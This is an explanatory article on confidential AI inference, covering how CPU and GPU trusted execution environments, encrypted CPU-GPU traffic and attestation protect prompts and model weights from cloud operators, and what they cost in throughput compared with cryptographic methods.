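# Confidential AI inference: how hardware protection and attestation work, and what they cost in throughput

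## What is confidential inference, and whom does it keep out?

Confidential inference means running an AI model on a computer whose owner cannot read the prompts, the answers or the model itself. The hardware provides the protection: the main processor (CPU) and the graphics processor (GPU) block all other software on the machine, including the software that normally controls it, from part of their memory, and they encrypt the data that passes between them. Before sending anything, a remote user can also request and check an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which device and software are running. These protections slow inference somewhat, by an amount that depends on the size of the model and how the operator runs it.

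### A patient record on a rented GPU

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise a patient's record. It has no suitable GPU, so it rents a server from a cloud provider and sends the record there. Encryption in transit, usually with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, protects the record on the network, and encryption at rest protects files on the disk. Neither protects data in use. An ordinary processor cannot compute on encrypted numbers, so the server decrypts the record on arrival and holds it in memory as plaintext.

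The record is not alone there. While the model runs, an ordinary server holds all of the following in readable form:

| Item | What it contains | Where it lies | Whose secret it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The record and the hospital's instructions | CPU memory, then GPU memory | The hospital's |
| Answer | The summary | GPU memory, then CPU memory | The hospital's |
| KV cache | Intermediate results for the text so far, stored so that the GPU need not recompute them | GPU memory | The hospital's, since they derive from the record |
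| Weights | The billions of numbers that the model learned in training | CPU memory during loading, then GPU memory | The model developer's |

A rented server is usually a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. The hypervisor, the host software that creates and runs virtual machines, assigns physical memory to each one and, on an ordinary server, can read all of that memory. So can the host operating system and any administrator with full rights on the host. Here, "machine owner" means the cloud provider, its administrators, the host operating system and the hypervisor.

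*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) also counts other tenants of the same cloud as possible attackers. In its example, which is similar to the hospital case, a thief steals health records that a cloud-hosted model is processing for an insurer. Even if the thief never publishes the records and only uses them to train another model, outsiders may be able to extract names, Social Security numbers and full medical histories from that model with ordinary queries.

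### Three parties and two uses

The hospital is the data owner here, the model's developer is the model owner, and the cloud provider is the machine owner. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the distrust among them. The model owner fears that an administrator will copy the weights. The data owner fears that the machine owner will look at the data and that the model owner will misuse it. The machine owner fears that a tenant's program may be malicious and try to break out into the host.

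One company can play two of these roles, which changes what needs protecting. If the hospital runs a model whose weights anyone can download, only the patient data needs hiding, and confidential inference keeps it from whoever operates the machine. If a developer instead installs its proprietary model in the hospital's own data centre, the hospital is the machine owner and the record never leaves the building, so the secret at risk is the weights. In the design that NVIDIA describes for this second use, the model arrives encrypted, and a key server releases the decryption key only after attestation has succeeded. When a proprietary model runs in a third party's cloud, both the user data and the weights need protection.

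The barrier keeps out the machine owner, but the program that runs the model is inside it and reads every prompt in plaintext. If the model owner wrote that program and it sends copies of prompts elsewhere, memory encryption will not stop it. The hospital therefore has to know which program is running, which is a large part of what attestation is for.

NVIDIA's design is supposed to protect against even the machine's owner. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who may control the boot firmware, the host operating system, the hypervisor and the attached devices. This attacker may also read the host's memory, tap and alter traffic between the CPU and GPU, install different GPU firmware, or remove and reinsert the GPU. The design cannot stop the owner from switching the machine off, and it does not claim to resist someone who opens the chip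 package and probes the connections inside.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Inference means running a trained model, and it has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and fills the KV cache. In decode, it produces the answer one token per step, and each step depends on the token before it.

The two phases have different measures of speed. Time to first token is how long the user waits for output to appear, and for a long record most of that wait is prefill. Tokens per second measures output speed during decode. For a single user, the natural comparison is reading speed, which Chrapek and colleagues put at about 200 milliseconds per word. An operator cares more about throughput, the total tokens per second the machine delivers to all its users.

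Throughput depends strongly on batch size, the number of requests the GPU handles together. To produce one token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from its memory. If it serves 64 requests in the same step, it can read the weights once for all 64. Total output rises, though each user waits somewhat longer for the next token.

A model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its result to the next. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights that researchers often use for tests, has 32 layers. The GPU runs each layer as several small programs called kernels, which it starts only when it receives commands to do so. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) explains that software on the CPU turns each request into commands, and a driver, the program that controls the GPU, submits them over the connection between CPU and GPU. Most of these commands launch kernels. If each layer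 used ten kernels, a figure chosen only for illustration, Llama-3-8B would need 320 launches to generate a single token. Confidential mode, the GPU setting that blocks host access to GPU memory, also encrypts this traffic, so any small delay per launch recurs hundreds of times per token.

### Why not compute on encrypted data?

Hardware protection requires trusting the companies that make the chips. Two cryptographic methods avoid this, and in principle either would let the hospital use a server it does not trust at all.

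With homomorphic encryption, the hospital encrypts the record, the server computes directly on the encrypted numbers without ever holding the decryption key, and the hospital decrypts the result. Multiparty computation instead splits every secret number into shares and gives them to parties who must not collude. In arithmetic modulo 100, where only the last two digits count, 42 can be split into the shares 87 and 55, because they add up to 142. Each share on its own looks random. If a second secret, 10, is split into 31 and 79, one party adds 87 and 31 to get 18, and the other adds 55 and 79 to get 34. These results add up to 52, the sum of the two secrets, and neither party has learned either secret.

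*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) explains why multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption are slow at operations other than addition. In multiparty computation, the parties must exchange messages to compute multiplications and nonlinear functions. A neural network contains many of both, so the connection between the parties becomes the bottleneck. Homomorphic encryption needs hardly any communication but far more computation. Each operation adds noise to the encrypted numbers, and after enough operations the server must run a computationally heavy refresh, called bootstrapping, before continuing. The method also supports only addition and multiplication, so the server must approximate all other functions with polynomials.

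Chrapek and colleagues put the slowdown from homomorphic encryption at up to 10,000 times, and even small image classifiers took minutes. Researchers have made large gains since. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B took 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token input on one H100, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for an input of the same length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

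At two bytes each, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so an unencrypted pass over a short prompt takes at least about 5 milliseconds. The 94.5 seconds is nearly 20,000 times that. Real unencrypted runs take longer than this minimum, so the true ratio is smaller, but probably still on the order of 10,000.

Decode is worse because the delay recurs with every token. In *ROSETTA* (2026), one token from Llama-3-8B took between 5.2 and 6.8 minutes on an A100, the GPU generation before the H100, depending on the length of the preceding text. At that rate, a 200-token summary of the hospital's record would take more than 17 hours. These figures are still uncertain. *Cachemir* (2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for the same model and type of GPU, but the reimplementation of its method in *ROSETTA* took over 8 minutes. Even at the lower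 figure, the summary would take more than five hours.

Multiparty computation has come further. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to secure hosted models, PUMA was the first such system that researchers tested on a 7-billion-parameter model, and it took about 5 minutes per token. In *FuseFSS* (2026), two servers with one GPU each processed a 64-token input with Llama-3.1-8B in 10.6 seconds, which is perhaps a thousand times slower than an unencrypted run. The servers need 160 gigabytes of key material prepared in advance, and Huang and colleagues point out that such keys work for only one inference. They also doubt that two servers in the same building, under the same provider, can count as non-colluding. Moving the servers apart slows inference. For BERT-base, a much smaller model, *FuseFSS* projects 3.4 seconds on a local network and 9.9 seconds over a wide-area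 one.

The cryptographic methods offer stronger guarantees because they rest on mathematics rather than on trust in a chip. But those guarantees don't always cover what a user would want. In the system that Fan and colleagues built, the server holds the weights in plaintext, so the system protects the hospital's record but doesn't protect a model owner who distrusts the host. It also assumes that the server follows the protocol, whereas the hardware approach also aims to detect tampering.

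Chrapek and colleagues measured a throughput loss of 4 to 8% for Llama 2 7B on an H100 in confidential mode. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks that put the hardware overhead below 7%. An operator can plan for a loss of a few per cent but not for a thousandfold slowdown, especially with models many times larger than 8 billion parameters, so anyone who wants confidential inference with a large model today uses hardware protection.

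### From Intel SGX to NVIDIA's Hopper

The hardware approach began with CPUs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor's memory and execution that the hardware closes to all other software, including the host's. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) create a TEE inside a single program. The processor blocks outside access to the protected region, encrypts what it writes to memory, and can sign a statement about the code it loaded. The original tools required programmers to divide an application by hand into protected and unprotected parts, which is awkward for software as large as an AI framework.

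Confidential virtual machines put more software inside the protected boundary than SGX does. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine and encrypt its memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds. Existing software runs in it largely unchanged. Chrapek and colleagues ran the same models under SGX and TDX and found TDX considerably easier to work with. However, the user must trust a complete guest operating system and all its services, whereas SGX can work with only a thin layer of system software.

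Neither technology extended to the GPU. Volos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a program that multiplies two matrices, the basic operation of machine learning. Even if the program runs inside a CPU TEE, an attacker with privileged access to the server can recover both matrices and the result, because the driver on the host controls how the GPU's memory is mapped. Their design, Graviton, would take this control away from the driver by routing all requests for GPU memory through the GPU's command processor, which would track who owns each region and refuse access to anyone else. No such GPU existed, so they emulated the new hardware functions on ordinary NVIDIA cards and measured overheads of 17 to 33%, mostly from encrypting and decrypting traffic to and from the GPU.

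Graviton also left the GPU's own memory unencrypted because it sits in the same package as the processor, where Volos and colleagues judged it extremely hard to tap. NVIDIA later left the H100's memory unencrypted for the same reason.

*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) proposed HIX a year after Graviton. HIX changed the connection between CPU and GPU but did not modify the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that HIX has no defence against physical attacks on that connection or on GPU memory. They also note that outsiders could only emulate Graviton because NVIDIA's hardware is proprietary, which meant that a working product had to come from a manufacturer.

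Confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs came with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Gu and colleagues record Hopper as the first commercial GPU design with this feature. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) documented the early-access release in July 2023. Microsoft followed in November with a preview that offered cloud customers H100s paired with AMD processors that support SEV-SNP (*Preview*, 2023). NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, which SEV-SNP provides. The mode became generally available with version 12.4 of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and at that point NVIDIA supported one GPU per virtual machine.

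## How does the hardware stop the machine owner from reading memory?

Hardware can encrypt a virtual machine's (VM's) memory, so that the hypervisor gets only unreadable bytes, or isolate it by blocking the hypervisor's access. CPUs encrypt a confidential VM's memory and check it for tampering. The H100 GPU isolates its memory but doesn't encrypt it. Prompts, answers and weights travel between the CPU and GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices. The machine owner can tap that connection, so the CPU and GPU encrypt the data before sending it.

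### A separate key for each virtual machine

AMD's server processors contain a security processor, separate from the cores that run ordinary software. It generates a random key each time a confidential VM starts (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). The key has 128 bits on AMD's Milan chips and 256 bits on the Genoa generation and later. The security processor loads the key directly into the memory controller, the circuit that handles all traffic between the CPU and its memory chips. The hypervisor runs on the ordinary cores and cannot read the key, even with full privileges.

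Every memory access by a virtual machine carries a number that identifies that machine. The memory controller uses the number to pick that machine's key, then uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) to encrypt what the machine writes and decrypt what it reads. If the hypervisor reads the page that holds the hospital's patient record, it gets ciphertext.

The record is in plaintext in the CPU's caches and registers. Encrypting every cache access would be far too slow, and the design treats everything inside the CPU package as trusted. But the registers still need protection because the hypervisor regularly interrupts the virtual machine and takes over the core. In AMD's first version of the technology, the processor saved the registers to memory in plaintext when this happened, so the hypervisor could read or change them. SEV-SNP saves them encrypted with the virtual machine's key.

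The ciphertext also depends on the physical address, so the same text looks different when stored in two places, and an attacker can't copy an encrypted block to another address and have it decrypt correctly there. However, writing the same value twice to the same address produces the same ciphertext. A hypervisor that watches the ciphertext can notice when a value recurs, and researchers have built practical attacks that exploit this. Recent AMD processors can also hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, and a virtual machine can refuse to start without that setting.

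### Tampering without the key

The hypervisor decides which physical page of memory lies behind each address that a virtual machine uses. It needs this power to share out memory among its virtual machines, but it can also abuse it without knowing any key. Suppose the hospital's virtual machine keeps a list of authorised doctors at address A. A malicious hypervisor could interfere in four ways:

- **Remapping:** it puts a different physical page behind address A.
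- **Replay:** it saves the encrypted list, waits until the hospital removes a doctor, and then restores the old copy.
- **Aliasing:** it puts the same physical page behind A and a second address, so that writing to one changes the other.
- **Corruption:** it overwrites the page with random bytes, which decrypt to garbage.

SEV-SNP counters these attacks with a table that has one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. The entry records which virtual machine owns the page and at which address the page belongs. The processor checks the entry whenever a virtual machine uses its private memory and whenever the hypervisor tries to write to a page that a virtual machine owns. The hypervisor can't overwrite the list or restore an old copy because it doesn't own the page. Aliasing fails because each entry holds only one address. The processor doesn't check the hypervisor's reads, since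 they return only ciphertext.

Remapping is harder to stop because the hypervisor has to be able to edit the table to assign memory. It can pick a new page and write an entry that gives the correct owner and address A. But the hardware marks every entry that the hypervisor edits as unvalidated, and only the virtual machine can validate it. The next time the virtual machine reads A, the processor raises an exception. Because the virtual machine has already validated A, the exception means that the page has been swapped, and the virtual machine should shut down. If it validated A again, the hypervisor could keep switching between the two pages. As long as the virtual machine never validates A a second time, a read from A returns the value the virtual machine last wrote there or raises an exception.

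Intel's TDX has the same aim. Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that TDX also detects replay, corruption and remapping. Unlike in SEV-SNP, a module signed by Intel maintains the address tables for private memory, and the hypervisor has to send its requests to that module.

The older versions of AMD's technology encrypt memory but lack the ownership table. NVIDIA's confidential mode accepts them, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP because of these attacks.

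A virtual machine also has to exchange data with network cards, disks and GPUs. These devices normally read and write memory without involving the CPU cores, but they don't have the virtual machine's key, and the hardware blocks them from its private pages. The virtual machine therefore marks some pages as shared. Devices can use those pages, but the hypervisor can also read and change them, so software must encrypt anything secret before putting it there. The shared memory that carries encrypted data to and from the GPU is called a staging buffer, or bounce buffer.

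### The fence around the GPU's memory

The record also has to be in plaintext inside the GPU while the model runs. NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how the GPU protects it. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the rest by adding monitoring code to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver, intercepting calls from the closed parts, and comparing what they saw with NVIDIA's patents. Their test machine paired H100s with AMD processors that support SEV-SNP.

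A host normally accesses a GPU's control registers and memory through windows in the CPU's address space. An administrator can use these windows to change the GPU's settings or copy a tenant's data. In confidential mode, the GPU turns most of its memory into a compute protected region and activates a firewall that blocks the host from that whole region and from nearly all the registers.

To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that plays the attacker and reads the H100's entire 16-megabyte register window, four bytes at a time. That makes about 4.2 million reads:

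| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The 99.78% figure overstates how much the firewall hides, because four-fifths of the window already returned only error codes with confidential mode off. The drop in non-zero values is more informative. By these percentages, about 333,000 fields gave the host a value with confidential mode off, and 1,042 did with it on. The host needs some of these registers to manage the GPU, but NVIDIA doesn't document what the rest do. Gu and colleagues consider them a possible risk and want NVIDIA to explain them.

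The machine owner has other ways to access a GPU. A server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use for remote maintenance, can normally query the GPU directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode limits the controller to basic health information. The mode also disables the GPU's hardware debugging port and its performance counters, because the counters could reveal what a program is doing.

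The GPU must also stop data from leaking out of the protected region. A faulty or malicious GPU program might try to copy the patient record into the small part of GPU memory that remains unprotected. But once a compute engine has used the protected region, the hardware blocks it from all other memory, and any write there causes a fault. NVIDIA adapted this from video playback, where its earlier GPUs kept the decoded frames of copy-protected films in a region that most engines could not copy them out of. In confidential mode, data leaves the protected region through engines that encrypt it on the way.

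The machine owner can switch confidential mode off, because the setting is in a memory chip attached to the GPU. But the change takes effect only when the GPU resets, and the reset deletes the keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the host can read it.

### Firmware and security engines

These protections depend on the GPU's firmware, which the machine owner might try to replace. The GPU therefore starts in stages, and each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next before running it. The GPU starts with the Foundation Security Processor, whose start-up code is in read-only memory. On some boards, a separate chip also checks that processor's firmware.

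The driver includes some of the GPU's firmware. When the confidential VM starts, the driver places these firmware files in unprotected memory, and the Foundation Security Processor copies in the first one and checks its signature. The host can read the files, but they contain no user data. If the host changes a file, its signature no longer matches and the GPU won't run it.

Three kinds of engine then handle the protected traffic. Gu and colleagues describe their roles as follows:

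| Engine | Main jobs | Can encrypt? | Can decrypt? | Session keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU, agrees on keys with the driver, exchanges commands and status messages with it | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Sets up the protected region, checks signed commands, erases freed memory | No | Yes | 6 |
| Copy engines | Move bulk data in and out of the protected region | Yes | Yes | 32 |

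The evidence for SEC2's role is partly indirect. According to NVIDIA's patents, SEC2 switches on confidential mode, but according to a talk at NVIDIA's 2023 developer conference, the Foundation Security Processor does. Both are inside the trusted part of the GPU, so the difference doesn't affect security. However, SEC2 can't encrypt, so the signals it sends back to the driver are unprotected and the machine owner can see them.

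SEC2 erases memory whenever the driver frees it, so the next program can't read old data. The driver splits a large area into chunks and signs the command to erase each one. SEC2 checks the signature and overwrites the chunk with zeros. Without the signatures, the hypervisor could alter these commands and leave a patient's data in place.

### How the CPU and GPU agree on keys

The driver in the confidential VM and the GPU need shared keys, but every message between them passes through hardware that the machine owner controls, so they use a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side picks a secret number, keeps it private and sends the other a public value computed from it. Each then combines the other's public value with its own secret, and both get the same result. An eavesdropper who records both public values can't feasibly compute that result. The exchange alone doesn't prove that the other party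 is a real GPU, since the hypervisor could answer in its place. The GPU's signed identity, which is part of attestation, rules that out.

The result is a master secret, from which both sides derive 44 separate keys. Of these, 32 are for the H100's eight logical copy engines. Each engine has four keys, one pair for user programs and one pair for the driver's privileged part. In each pair, one key is for data going to the GPU and the other is for data coming back.

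The encryption method, AES-GCM, attaches an authentication tag to each message. The tag depends on the key, the ciphertext and a counter that goes up with every message. The sender and receiver each keep their own count. If the hypervisor resends message 7 after the GPU has accepted it, the GPU checks the tag against count 8, the check fails, and the GPU rejects the message. The same check catches any change to the ciphertext. The counter also makes identical prompts encrypt to different ciphertexts, whereas identical writes to the same address in CPU memory produce the same ciphertext.

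AES-GCM becomes unsafe if a counter value is reused with the same key, so the software has to replace the keys before the counter runs out. According to NVIDIA (2025), in its release notes for driver version 580, Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, could not yet replace their keys during a session, and neither could groups of Hopper GPUs that share one virtual machine. In such a Hopper group, an application crashes when the counter runs out, and the user has to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

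### How commands reach the GPU

The GPU takes its work from command queues. Ordinarily these are in memory that the CPU and GPU share, where the hypervisor could rewrite them. In confidential mode they belong in the GPU's protected region, which the CPU can't write to.

Gu and colleagues traced how the driver gets around this for memory-management commands, where its source code is open. The driver first writes fixed set-up commands in unprotected memory and signs them, but doesn't encrypt them because they contain no secrets. SEC2 checks the signature and creates 16 protected queues, enough for the largest number of jobs that can run at once. Each queue starts with a permanent instruction that decrypts the next piece of work into the protected region, where the GPU runs it. From then on, the driver only has to encrypt its commands and leave them in a staging buffer.

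Kernel launches, which matter most for inference, go through a closed-source part of the driver. Gu and colleagues expect them to take a similar route through SEC2, while Asad and Grunseid say they use an encrypted command channel that ends at the GSP. In both accounts, the commands are encrypted while they cross PCIe.

### One prompt, from the hospital to the GPU and back

Take the hospital's request for a summary, running on an H100. The table gives the state of the prompt at each stop:

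| Stop | State of the prompt | Who holds the key |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Encrypted with TLS | The hospital's computer and the program in the confidential VM |
| CPU caches and registers | Plaintext, isolated | No key involved |
| Confidential VM's private memory | Encrypted, with checks against tampering | The CPU's security processor and memory controller |
| Staging buffer | Encrypted with AES-GCM; the host can read only the ciphertext | The driver in the confidential VM and a GPU copy engine |
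| PCIe | The same ciphertext | The same two |
| GPU's protected region | Plaintext, isolated | No key involved |
| GPU's compute engines | Plaintext, isolated | No key involved |

The TLS connection has to end inside the confidential VM. Cloud services often decrypt incoming traffic on a separate machine that distributes requests among servers. If the provider did that here, it could read the record before the hardware protection applied. In a correct set-up, the network card places the TLS ciphertext in shared memory, and the VM copies it into private memory and decrypts it there.

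The program then converts the text into numeric tokens. The driver encrypts them with a copy engine's key and puts the ciphertext in the staging buffer. The copy engine fetches it over PCIe, checks the tag, and decrypts the tokens into the protected region. Someone with a PCIe analyser, a common hardware debugging tool, would record only ciphertext.

The weights took the same route when the program loaded the model. The weights, tokens and KV cache are now all in the protected region in plaintext, and the GPU computes on them as it would in normal mode.

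The answer takes the reverse route, usually one token at a time, so data moves from GPU to CPU at every decode step. A copy engine encrypts each new token with its key for outgoing data and writes the ciphertext to a staging buffer. The driver decrypts it into the virtual machine's private memory, the program turns it back into text, and TLS protects it on the way to the hospital.

Gu and colleagues could only partly confirm this path, again because the relevant software is closed. They saw the driver collect keys for the copy engines and SEC2, and inferred how it uses them. Asad and Grunseid later observed part of the return trip directly on a B200, a Blackwell data-centre GPU, and found that ordinary CPU code decrypts what the GPU sends back, one staging buffer at a time. While copying 8.25 gibibytes from the GPU to the CPU, they recorded 17,505 calls to the decryption function of OpenSSL,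 a widely used encryption library. The calls processed 8.44 gibibytes in total, at about 517 kilobytes each, which matches the size of the staging buffer.

### Does the GPU encrypt its own memory?

In confidential mode, the H100 does not encrypt data in GPU memory. Anyone who got past the firewall or physically reached the memory would find the weights and prompts in plaintext.

NVIDIA leaves the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unencrypted because its location makes it hard to probe, which was also the reasoning of Graviton's designers. A CPU's memory chips are usually on removable modules, and an attacker can insert a probe between a module and its socket. HBM shares a package with the GPU and has no exposed wiring, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe tiny internal connections. Gu and colleagues consider this technically difficult and very likely to destroy the chip.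 Leaving HBM unencrypted also means the GPU doesn't have to decrypt the model's weights each time it reads them, which it does at every decode step.

Chrapek and colleagues consider the unencrypted memory a weakness, and partly because of it, they rate the security of CPU TEEs as stricter. They write that NVIDIA fixed the problem in the B100, another Blackwell GPU, by encrypting its HBM. They did not test the B100 because no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode at the time.

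NVIDIA's documents don't support that claim. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the confidential modes of Hopper and Blackwell, and they present encryption between GPUs as new in Blackwell but list no such change for HBM. They mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories", but that sentence also covers Hopper, so it doesn't show that Blackwell added memory encryption.

NVIDIA states in the release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The B200's entry has no such statement. The difference makes sense if NVIDIA encrypts memory only when it is outside the GPU package, because the B200, like the H100, uses HBM inside the package.

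Asad and Grunseid's account of the B200 also suggests that HBM is unencrypted, though less clearly. Their introduction describes data as encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the system encrypts covers only copies over PCIe, commands and traffic between GPUs. They also found that confidential mode hardly affected the speed of computation on the GPU. Unencrypted HBM would explain this, but so could a fast enough encryption circuit.

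In these documents, NVIDIA doesn't explicitly rule out HBM encryption on the B200, but a customer should assume that the B200 isolates its memory without encrypting it unless NVIDIA states otherwise.

### From Hopper to Blackwell

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. This traffic leaves the GPU package, so someone with physical access to the server could tap it. Hopper GPUs don't encrypt it. To send data securely between two Hopper GPUs, software would have to encrypt it on the first, pass it through unprotected memory and decrypt it on the second.

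NVIDIA instead offers a mode for Hopper called Protected PCIe. It assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one confidential VM, so no other tenant shares them. Traffic to and from the CPU is encrypted as usual, but traffic between the GPUs is in plaintext. Gu and colleagues attribute this choice to performance.

Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic. According to a reply in the developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, they run at or near the speed of the connection itself. Software support came later. With the August 2025 driver, a confidential VM could still use only one Blackwell GPU, a limit that NVIDIA called temporary. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models on eight B200s with encrypted NVLink. NVIDIA now lists the same support for the B300, a later Blackwell model, with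 up to eight GPUs.

| GPU | GPU memory | Traffic between CPU and GPU | Traffic between GPUs in one confidential VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 (Hopper) | Isolated, unencrypted | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Unencrypted, up to eight GPUs |
| B200, B300 (Blackwell) | Isolated, probably unencrypted | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted, up to eight GPUs |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Isolated and encrypted | Encrypted, through staging buffers | One GPU per confidential VM as of August 2025 |

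NVIDIA also designed Blackwell to work without staging buffers, using a method called Trusted I/O. The confidential VM first verifies the GPU, then lets it read and write private memory directly, while hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe connection. The CPU and any switch between it and the GPU must also support this method. Gu and colleagues note that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver supported only staging buffers on Hopper and Blackwell. Linux first supported encrypting the PCIe connection in version 6.19, released in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid's tests that June used a newer NVIDIA driver, but still with staging buffers.

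## How can a remote user check the machine before sending data?

The hospital can't inspect a rented server in person. A dishonest machine owner could leave confidential mode off and claim it is on, or start the confidential VM with an altered program that copies every prompt. Attestation lets the hospital detect both before it sends the patient record. The CPU and the GPU each produce a signed report on their hardware and software, and a program called a verifier compares those reports with what the hospital expects.

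### The parts of an attestation

Attestation relies on digital signatures. A signer produces signatures with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. The manufacturer burns a secret into each chip during production, and the chip's signing key depends on that secret. The chip is designed so that no software on the host can read the secret.

The verifier must also check that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip, because the machine owner could create a key pair and write a program that imitates a GPU. The manufacturer therefore issues a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a genuine chip. The manufacturer uses its most important key, the root key, to sign only a few other keys, and those sign the certificates for individual chips. The verifier follows this chain up to the root. It needs its own trusted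 copy of the root certificate, because an attacker could otherwise supply a false chain with a false root.

The signed report contains measurements, which are cryptographic hashes: short numbers, each computed from a file or a setting. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A hash alone doesn't show whether the file is safe, so the verifier also needs reference values, which are the hashes of approved versions.

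The report also has to be recent. The machine's owner could save a good report, install different firmware, and then send the old report, whose signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip includes it in the report before signing. The verifier can then reject a saved report because it contains the wrong number.

### Checking the GPU

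Gu and colleagues traced the GPU check on an H100. The verifier ran inside the confidential VM and began by collecting five certificates:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key for checking the report |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies this individual GPU as a genuine NVIDIA product |
| Provisioner | Driver | Contains the public key for checking the device identity certificate |
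| Model | Driver | Connects the provisioner certificate to the root |
| Root | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | Anchors the chain |

The GPU signs reports with an attestation key. It derives this key each time it starts by combining its fused secret with measurements of its firmware, so different firmware leads to a different key. The GPU's permanent identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key, not the reports.

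The verifier checks the signatures in the chain, then queries an NVIDIA server to find out whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, for instance because a key leaked. NVIDIA can't wait for a leaked key's certificate to expire, because expiry may be thousands of years away. In a sample result that Intel (2026) published for two Blackwell GPUs, the GPU's certificate chain expires on the last day of the year 9999.

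Next, the verifier requests the report and checks its signature. The report holds 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. The verifier uses these version numbers to download the matching reference manifests from NVIDIA. These are signed files that list the permitted hashes. The verifier checks the manifests' certificates and signatures, then compares the measurements with the permitted hashes. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU fails the check.

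If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its READY state, in which it accepts work. Accounts differ on what enforces this step. Asad and Grunseid, who worked with Blackwell, report that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. Gu and colleagues found that on the H100, the driver and GPU agree on keys earlier, during start-up, and the user decides after the check whether to proceed. In that case, protection depends on software in the confidential VM to run the check and act on the result, so the hospital needs proof that the VM is running that software.

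### Checking the confidential VM

On AMD processors, the security processor measures the VM while loading it. It starts with an initial digest and updates it for every page of memory:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, address, page type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Because each digest depends on the one before it, the final value changes if anyone alters a byte, loads a page at a different address or changes the order of the pages. According to Asad and colleagues, this launch measurement typically covers the VM's firmware, the Linux kernel and its start-up options, a small initial file system, and the virtual processor's initial state.

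The launch measurement doesn't cover files that the VM loads from disk later, which normally include the inference program and the model. Developers can extend it to these files with a hash tree. They hash every block of the disk, then hash groups of those hashes, and repeat this until a single root hash remains. If the measured start-up files include the root hash, the launch measurement indirectly covers the whole disk. A Linux component called dm-verity then checks each block against the tree whenever the VM reads it. Tinfoil, a company that offers confidential inference, uses this method and mounts the disks read-only.

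The AMD report is about one kilobyte long. Besides the measurement, it contains firmware versions, security settings and a 64-byte field that software in the VM can fill with any data. The chip derives its signing key from its fused secrets and its firmware version, so a firmware update produces a new key. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key.

Besides validating the signature, the verifier must compare the launch measurement with the expected value, confirm that debugging is off, reject firmware with known flaws and check that the 64-byte field contains its nonce. These checks happen after launch, so an altered VM would already have run for a while. To prevent this on AMD hardware, the VM's owner can sign the expected measurement in advance, and the security processor will refuse to start a VM that doesn't match.

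Intel's process has an extra step. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the TDX module produces the report and a quoting enclave, a separate Intel TEE on the same host, signs it. Intel calls the signed report a quote. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), another Intel enclave certifies the quoting enclave's key, and Intel supplies the certificates needed to check it. Like AMD's report, the quote has a 64-byte field for the VM's own data.

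### One verdict from two reports

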